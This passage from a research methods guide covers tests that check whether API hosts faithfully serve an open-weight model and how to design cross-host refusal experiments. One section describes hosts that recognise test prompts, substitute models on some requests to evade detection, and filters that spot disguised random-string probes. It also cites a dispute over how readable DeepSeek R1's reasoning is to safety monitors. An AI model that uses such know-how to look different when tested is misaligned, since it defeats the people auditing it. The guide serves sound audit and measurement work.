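where $d$ is the share of questions on which the hosts disagree and $n$ is the number of questions. For 500 questions, *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) gives 4.0 points if the hosts disagree on 10% of them and 2.8 points if they disagree on 5%. Detecting a one-point difference at 10% disagreement would take about 7,800 questions.

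A researcher can shorten the test by leaving out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times at a low temperature on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 such questions. The remaining questions included 1,662 of the 1,864 whose correctness changed with the 8-bit cache. The shorter set is useful for comparing hosts, but its scores don't measure the model's accuracy on the full benchmark.

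### Random strings as fingerprints

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that asks an endpoint for random digits or bits and needs no marked questions. Models are bad at randomness, and each is biased in its own way. For example, at its lowest reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its strings of digits with 274.

The researcher first collects strings from a trusted endpoint for the model and from other models that a dishonest host might substitute. The researcher then trains a classifier to tell the models' strings apart, and it scores each new string by how atypical it is of the claimed model. In a test on 17 models accessed through OpenRouter, the classifier identified the right model 68% of the time from one string and 98% of the time from 32.

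IRIS can also look for a host that uses a cheaper model for only some requests. If $P$ is the claimed model's distribution of answers, $R$ the substitute's and $\varepsilon$ the share of requests that go to the substitute, the researcher receives answers from

$$Q_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R.$$

Suppose the substitute gives a telltale string with probability $q$ and the claimed model almost never does. To have a chance of at least $1-\delta$ of seeing one, the researcher needs about

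$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

queries. If the host replaces 10% of requests and half of the substitute's strings are telltale, 60 queries give a 95% chance. Halving the replaced share doubles the number of queries. But if the claimed model also produces such strings fairly often, halving the share roughly quadruples the number.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such hosts by mixing real answers from pairs of models. With 80 queries, they got these results:

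| Share of requests replaced | Detected |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

These are averages over the 218 of 272 pairs whose strings differed enough for the test. The other pairs were often closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models. Some pairs had false-alarm rates well above the average, including one at 56%. A stricter version of the test reduced the highest rate to 39%, but it detected only 78% of hosts that replaced 30% of requests.

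The researchers compared real hosts' endpoints for three open-weight models on OpenRouter and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They could perfectly distinguish two Mistral Nemo hosts that both declared 8-bit precision. The only pair they couldn't tell apart served Llama 3.3 70B in two different 16-bit formats. These results show that detectable differences between hosts are normal, and therefore poor evidence of fraud. The comparison had no trusted reference, so it doesn't show which hosts were faithful to the weights.

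IRIS is designed to ignore modest changes in temperature, and it flagged them only 8% of the time. That suits a customer who wants to catch a host substituting a cheaper model, but a researcher who wants to catch a host ignoring the temperature setting would do better with Model Equality Testing.

### Probabilities from the developer's endpoint

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a first-party endpoint as the reference. This endpoint must report the probabilities of possible next tokens and be able to continue a text that another host began. The host under test only has to return text. The researchers work for Tencent, which competes in cloud computing with some of the companies they tested, but they have published their code.

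In the first part of the test, the host answers 12 fixed prompts 50 times each, with one token per answer. The researchers compare the share $q_i$ of each answer with the probability $p_i$ at the developer's endpoint, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

In the earlier example, where "red" is at 80% on the reference and 50% on the endpoint, the value is 0.22. A small sample would give a positive value even for a perfect copy, so the researchers estimate this excess and subtract it.

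DeepSeek's own endpoint scored −0.0007, close to the ideal of zero. The six third-party routes to DeepSeek models scored between 0.12 (DeepInfra) and 0.57 (Aliyun), and all six differed significantly from the reference. The p-values may be somewhat too small, because the calculation treats repeated requests as independent and ignores uncertainty in the reference.

The second part looks for occasional large deviations that an average could hide. The host writes 20 texts of 500 tokens, and the developer's endpoint calculates how probable each token was. If $p_t$ is the reference's distribution at position $t$ and $y_t$ the token the host chose, the deviation for a text is

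$$D_{500}=\left|\frac{1}{500}\sum_{t=1}^{500}\bigl(-\ln p_t(y_t)-H(p_t)\bigr)\right|,$$

where $H(p_t)$, the entropy, is the surprise to expect on average from the reference itself. The terms should average out to about zero if the host behaves like the reference. StreamLake had the smallest median deviation of all seven endpoints but the second-largest maximum. With only 20 texts per host, such extremes rest on very few observations.

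A large distance from the reference didn't reliably mean worse answers. Wu and colleagues found little relationship between either measure and accuracy on science questions. DigitalOcean had the largest deviations in the second part. Its pass rate on a set of agent tasks fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model to 13.6% on the quarter with the most. This is only weak evidence that the deviations did harm, because longer tasks are usually harder and DigitalOcean's gap from the comparison endpoint didn't grow steadily with exposure.

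### Tracking one endpoint over time

The cheapest method compares an endpoint with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a'_i$ are the averages for token $i$ in two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens observed, the difference is

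$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\bar a_i-\bar a'_i|.$$

Random splits of the data again give a p-value. In laboratory tests with ten requests per period, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Testing an endpoint hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at the prices the researchers assumed, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is about 0.86 per endpoint per year. No host confirmed a change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. At least one change, on a Chutes endpoint, may have been harmless. The tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

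The method has two main limits. Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints the researchers could reach returned these probabilities. And because the method uses only the first token, it can't detect a change that affects only later text, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

The table compares the five tests.

| Test | Access needed | Queries to the endpoint | What it detects | What it can miss |
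|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | Text, and samples from a reference | 200–250 per test | Different models, fine-tuning, wrong temperature, some quantization | 8-bit quantization of some models |
| Paired scores (Kübler and colleagues) | Text, and a reference's results on the same questions | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Lower accuracy | Changes that cancel out |
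| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | Text, and samples from a trusted endpoint and other models | 80 in the main simulation | Substitution, even of some requests | Close relatives, changes in temperature |
| Ventor-QTest (Wu and colleagues) | Text, and probabilities from a reference | 600 short answers and 20 long texts | Average shifts and occasional large deviations | Faults in tool calls or image processing |
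| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Probabilities from the endpoint | 10–24 per period | Very small changes over time | Faults present from the start |

### Hosts that recognize a test

A dishonest host could recognize test prompts and answer them with the real model while using a cheaper one for everything else. Fixed benchmarks are especially vulnerable because the host can look for their questions. Cai and colleagues also showed that asking a model for its name is unreliable. A hidden system prompt can make it give a false one, and models served honestly rarely stated their own size or precision correctly.

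A host can also avoid detection by swapping the model on only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of an 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest host.

Requests for random strings are easy to recognize too. Zhang and colleagues reworded theirs in four ways, such as asking for coin tosses, and a simple keyword classifier still caught three of the four. They got past a second filter, which looked for answers made up only of bits, by asking for the bits inside a line of a device log. A host that understood the meaning of the requests could still pick them out. Keeping the prompts secret prevents the host from preparing answers in advance, but Wu and colleagues point out that the host can still inspect each prompt when it arrives.

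If a researcher tests with the experiment's own prompts, the host will find it much harder to recognize the test and treat it differently from the experiment. Model Equality Testing works with any prompts, and paired scores work with any questions the researcher can mark. Testing this way protects the experiment's results even if the host treats other customers worse.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on the seller. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed an identity check, and one sold as GPT-5 appeared to be the small model GLM-4-9B. With an established host, a mismatch seems more likely to come from an accidental fault than from elaborate deception.

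### Trusted hardware

Some recent processors let a customer check an endpoint without relying on its answers. They can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. In a check called attestation, the hardware produces a signed record of what it loaded, and the customer compares this record with the expected fingerprints of the software and weights. The customer then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the host.

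Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B in vLLM on one H100 GPU. With one request at a time, the protected version produced 15% fewer tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to the load on a commercial service, it produced 3% fewer, though the first token took 16% longer.

The greater obstacle is that hosts have to offer attestation. They need suitable hardware, and customers need open-source serving software and published fingerprints to compare with the record. Attestation also confirms only which software and weights ran, and the software may still have bugs. A host could have proved that it was running the official Kimi K2 weights on an unmodified copy of vLLM 0.11.0 and still lost most of the model's tool calls.

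## How should an experiment control for and report the serving stack?

Researchers should choose a serving stack that fits their claim, keep it fixed, and repeat part of the experiment on a second stack. They should also save enough detail for someone else to find a fault later.

A dispute over the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 shows why experiments should control for the host and report it. Safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, which requires that people can understand it. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that R1's reasoning was often gibberish, with an average illegibility score of 4.30 from a judge model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the writer nostalgebraist reran the experiment on the host Novita instead of Targon, and the score fell to 2.30. Answers from Novita were also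 wrong less often (28.8%, compared with 40.3%), so the fault was probably at Targon, although both hosts appear to have used FP8 precision. Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results, and said that testing R1's abilities on several hosts beforehand would have been better than trusting their precision labels. Jose's published logs recorded which host had answered, which made the problem much easier to trace.

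### Matching the stack to the claim

| Claim | Suitable stack | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's weights make it refuse harmful requests | Official weights on hardware the researcher controls, with known settings | A fault in the researcher's own stack |
| People who use a product get refusals | The product itself, with an ordinary account and default settings | The product changes after the test |
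| Model A refuses more often than model B | Stacks that don't differ systematically between the models | A fault that affects only one model |

The comparison between models is the hardest of these to set up, because researchers disagree about what makes it fair.

### One setup for all models, or the best setup for each?

An experiment can test every model the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this for the benchmarks it runs itself. It gives every model an empty system prompt, uses each API's default temperature, runs most models 16 times on the science test GPQA Diamond and publishes most of its logs. This makes it less likely that one model scores higher because its supporters tried harder to get a good result.

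Testing every model with the same setup can put some at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the agent software moved scores on a programming benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If the setup suits a model poorly, its score partly reflects that mismatch.

The alternative is to give each model its best setup. For an index of overall ability, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and host. METR (2024), which tests models for dangerous abilities, tries hard to get the best out of a model for safety reasons. Once a model is widely available, many users will try many approaches, and a single plain setup could miss what they find.

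However, taking the best score tends to overstate a model's performance. If ten setups are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the ten will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The highest of two will be only 1.7 points too high, so a model tried in more setups gains an unfair lead. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the setup on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

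*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes testing a model with both a standard setup and the company's preferred one, and reporting both results. This is a good solution if the budget allows it. If not, a sensible compromise is to follow each developer's instructions for whatever the model learned in training, such as its chat template and the handling of earlier reasoning, and keep everything else the same, including the engine version, length limit and scoring. For refusals, the best setup also depends on the purpose of the test. A developer may consider the setup with the most refusals best, while someone assessing misuse needs the one with the fewest.

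### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to compare how often three models refuse harmful requests. Models A and B are open-weight and model C is closed. The test has 400 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Without the harmless requests, a faulty endpoint that refuses everything would look very safe.

| Arm | Models | Stack | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server | A and B | Official weights on a rented server, same engine version | 500 |
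| Commercial host | A and B | One host that serves both models | 500 |
| Developer's API | C | Direct requests, no router | 500 |
| Reseller | C | A cloud reseller without optional filters | 500 |
| App | C | Consumer app, a new chat for each request | 100 |

The own-server and commercial-host arms each test both models. Testing A on one host and B on the other would cost half as much, but the researcher couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the model or the host. The app arm is necessary only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about C's ordinary users.

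The reseller arm tests whether C's result depends on its developer's API. Comments on *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your…* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, give some reason to expect differences. One user found a prompt that Claude always answered correctly on Amazon Bedrock but only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's API. Another got stray words such as "pigeons" from Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter, even with Anthropic as the host, but not from Anthropic's API directly. These were informal tests of single prompts, so they don't show how common such differences are.

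### Reading an interaction

An interaction means that the gap between the models depends on the host. If $A_1$ and $B_1$ are the refusal rates on the researcher's server and $A_2$ and $B_2$ the rates at the commercial host, it is

$$(A_2-B_2)-(A_1-B_1).$$

Here are three invented results for the harmful requests:

| Pattern | A, own server | B, own server | A, host | B, host | Gap on own server | Gap at host | Interaction |
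|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Unequal shift | 90% | 80% | 88% | 70% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Reversal | 90% | 80% | 76% | 84% | 10 | −8 | −18 |

If the host shifts both models' refusal rates equally, the gap between them stays the same, and the researcher can report that A refuses 10 points more often. If the shifts are unequal but A still refuses more on both stacks, the size of the gap is uncertain. If the order reverses, the data don't support any general statement about which model refuses more.

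Averaging the results in the last case would hide the problem, because A would still lead by one point. It is better to look for a fault by comparing the tokens in the two prompts, checking the sampling settings and reading the answers that changed. If B's template at the host is wrong, the researcher should correct it or change hosts, then rerun both models.

The interaction is harder to measure than either gap. If the four rates in the unequal-shift example were independent, the 10-point gap on the researcher's server would have a standard error of 2.5 points, but the 8-point interaction would have one of 3.8. It would only just count as statistically significant. The researcher can usually do better by calculating the interaction separately for each request. With 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance, request $i$ has the value

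$$d_i=(a_{i2}-b_{i2})-(a_{i1}-b_{i1}),$$

and the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{400}$. Even then, an interaction close to zero may have a wide margin of error, which is not proof that the hosts are equivalent.

Changes in percentage points can be misleading when rates are close to 100%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moving to the commercial host lowers A's refusal rate from 98% to 96% and B's from 80% to 67%. B's rate falls by 13 points and A's by only 2, but the odds of compliance roughly double for both models. The researcher should therefore report all four rates, not only the interaction.

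Results from two stacks are also limited evidence about hosts in general. If A leads on both, the evidence is stronger than a lead on one would be, but a third host might have a fault that neither has.

C can't run on the same stacks as A and B, so the researcher can't measure this kind of interaction for it. Suppose C refuses 95% of harmful requests through its developer's API and 93% through the reseller, while A refuses 90% and 88% on its two stacks. C leads by 3 to 7 points, depending on which stacks are compared. These results support the claim that C, as served by its developer and the reseller, refuses more harmful requests than A does on its two stacks, but some of the lead may come from hidden instructions or classifiers that both of C's stacks share.

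### Fixing the host

When a router chooses the host, two runs of the same experiment can use different mixes of hosts. According to the LessWrong post, logs for the model QwQ-32B show that one run got 90% of its answers from Nebius and 10% from DeepInfra, while another run with the same configuration got 15% from Nebius and 85% from DeepInfra.

OpenRouter's documentation lists the options that prevent this. The table gives the most useful ones for an experiment.

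| Option | Default | For an experiment | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| `only` | Any host | The full name of one endpoint | A company's short name can match several endpoints |
| `allow_fallbacks` | On | Off | The host can still change its own software |
| `require_parameters` | Off | On | The host may apply a setting incorrectly |
| `quantizations` | Any precision | The precision the experiment needs | Hosts with the same label can behave differently |
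| `data_collection` | Hosts may store prompts | "deny" for private test questions | Fewer hosts are available |

Researchers who list preferred hosts in OpenRouter's `order` option also need to turn fallbacks off, because otherwise OpenRouter tries other hosts when none of the listed ones is working. With fallbacks off, it returns the host's error instead. The researcher may have to retry later, but the log won't contain an answer from an unexpected host.

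An expensive host may use lower precision than a cheaper one. The LessWrong post found that the provider of the most expensive endpoint for Llama 3.3 70B declared 8-bit precision, while a cheaper provider declared 16-bit. A setting that a host supports may also fail to work. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting didn't reach Amazon's endpoint correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A researcher who varies a setting should check that it has an effect, for example by counting reasoning tokens.

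### Running the conditions together

Even if an experiment uses only one host, that host can change partway through. Suppose an update halfway through lowers every model's refusal rate by 6 points. If all of model A's requests came before the update and all of model B's came after it, A's refusal rate would look 6 points too high relative to B's. If the script alternates between the models, the update lowers both averages by 3 points and the comparison stays correct.

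The researcher should therefore put all requests into one randomly ordered queue, or send each request to every model within a few minutes. Wang and colleagues sent each question to the apps and APIs within seconds of each other. They also rotated the five trials among several accounts, so that a hidden product test on one account would affect the results less.

A small control set can reveal changes that affect every condition. In this design, it could be 50 of the harmful requests, sent to each endpoint at the start and end of every day. Requests that the model refuses only some of the time are the most informative. A set this small would detect only large changes. If 10% of the answers normally differ between repeats, the formula for paired scores in the previous section shows that 50 requests can reliably detect a shift of about 12.5 percentage points or more. Detecting smaller changes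 would require more requests or one of the statistical tests of endpoints.

### Keeping errors apart from refusals

An experiment should record each request under one of five outcomes: the model complied, the model refused, a filter blocked the request or answer, the answer was cut off, or an error occurred. An empty answer should count as an error unless a filter caused it. When Epoch AI tested open-weight models at different hosts, some hosts returned rate-limit errors, some sent empty answers, and others cut answers off below the limit they advertised.

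Leaving out errors can bias a refusal rate, because refusals are usually short, while helpful answers are often long and so more likely to time out. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 400 requests, and 20 of its 100 helpful answers time out. If the researcher drops the timeouts, the refusal rate rises from 75% to 78.9%. It is safer to retry them under the same rule in every arm and save each attempt. If some still fail, the researcher can report the range from counting them all as compliance to counting them all as refusals. If all 20 still fail in this example, the range is 75% to 80%.

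The raw records should include the complete request and response, the time, the host, the number of attempts and the reason each answer ended. A table of final labels isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether a response was a refusal or was empty.

### What the response fields guarantee

Closed models return some information about the stack, but less than their field names may suggest.

| Information | What it can show | What it doesn't guarantee |
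|---|---|---|
| Claude model ID | Which fixed set of weights answered | That routing, classifiers and sampling code stayed the same |
| OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` | A new value points to a change in OpenAI's configuration or the request's settings | That an unchanged value will give the same answer |
| OpenAI's `service_tier` | Which processing tier handled the request | That it was the tier the researcher asked for |
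| OpenAI's `finish_reason` | Whether the answer ended normally, reached its length limit or triggered a filter | That an answer that ended normally is complete or correct |

Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but its *Model IDs and versioning* warns that updates to the surrounding infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Claude IDs from the 4.6 generation onward are fixed even though they contain no date. For some older models, a name without a date is an alias for the latest version, so researchers should use the dated ID.

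OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the fingerprint as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. The fingerprint also changes when the researcher changes the request's settings, so two experimental conditions may have different fingerprints even when the serving stack is the same. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* adds that answers often vary somewhat even when the fingerprint and the random seed are the same. OpenAI's *Chat* reference now marks the fingerprint as deprecated and optional, so a script shouldn't depend on it. OpenAI has also deprecated the seed setting.

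Providers also shut down closed models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists an announced shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for gpt-5.3-chat-latest, which Wang and colleagues compared with GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT. After a shutdown, researchers can check an old result only by using saved responses.

### What papers report

Many papers don't even name the engine. For *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. With a language model's help, they found 9,018 whose researchers had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers without a link to code, only 820 (36%) named the engine.

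Sharing code doesn't always solve the problem. The survey found 6,098 papers that linked directly to a GitHub repository, but 460 of those repositories were missing, empty or contained only documentation. Of the remaining 5,638 repositories, 1,778 didn't describe the software environment, and the 3,860 that did don't always include version numbers. The survey didn't measure how often papers with code also named the engine in their text, so the 36% doesn't apply to all 9,018 papers.

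Pape and colleagues recommend reporting different details for each kind of access:

| Access | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Own or rented hardware | Engine and version, exact weights and precision, hardware, sampling settings, chat template and optimizations, preferably with a copy of the software environment |
| One host or developer | Company, exact model ID, date, all API settings, and any version or fingerprint in the response |
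| Router | Router and API version, routing rules, the host and model behind each answer where available, and whether retries and fallbacks were on |

They also advise researchers to publish the score for each question, which allows paired tests, and to report variation between repeated runs separately from differences between engines. If an earlier paper doesn't name its engine, researchers should rerun its method on their own engine instead of comparing their results with the published score. A refusal experiment should also report the system prompt, the filter settings and the number of blocked requests.

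### What it costs

Keeping the same host and saving the records takes almost no effort, but running the weights oneself is harder. According to Willison, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B takes up 807 GB. A server with eight H100 GPUs has only 640 GB of GPU memory. Smaller quantized copies exist, but a researcher who uses one is testing altered weights.

Renting a server may cost less than many researchers expect. A commenter on the LessWrong post roughly estimated, with Claude's help, that running DeepSeek R1 on eight rented H200 GPUs costs about $3 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 on OpenRouter. The estimate assumes the server processes many prompts together. Sending one request at a time makes exact repeats easier but would cost 10 to 100 times more. At these rates, 500 answers of about 1,000 tokens each would cost $1.50 in large batches or $15 to $150 one at a time. Setup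 and idle time between tests could easily cost more than that.

A researcher who can't run the weights can use the developer's own API as the main stack and repeat the test on another host. But Epoch AI notes that developers' APIs often have weaker data-security guarantees than other hosts, which may make them unsuitable for private test questions. If two full runs are too expensive, repeating 100 requests on a second host can still expose a serious fault.

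The app arm is slow and may break the app's terms. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they reached a platform's limit. At that pace, sending 100 requests five times would take about ten hours. They warn that an app's terms may forbid automated browsing even for research, so the researcher should check them first. Typing the requests by hand is an alternative, but it is practical only for a small test. If neither automation nor typing by hand is possible, the paper should limit its claims about C to the API.

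### A model methods paragraph

The details below are invented.

> Models A and B ran in vLLM 0.31.0 on a rented server with eight H200 GPUs. Both used the official 16-bit weights (revisions a41c and 90fe), the developer's chat template and recommended sampling settings, no system prompt, and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Prefix caching was off. Both models also answered the same 500 requests at host H through OpenRouter, with one named 8-bit endpoint per model and fallbacks off. Model C answered through its developer's API (ID C-2026-09-01, no system prompt, automatic fallback off) and through reseller R without optional filters. A script sent all requests in random order between 2 and 6 November 2026. Refusals on a control set of 50 requests stayed within 4 points at every endpoint. Two raters labelled each reply without knowing which model had written it. The results list 14 filter blocks, 9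 errors and 6 cut-off answers separately from refusals. The online archive contains the software environment, raw requests and responses, host names, times and individual labels.
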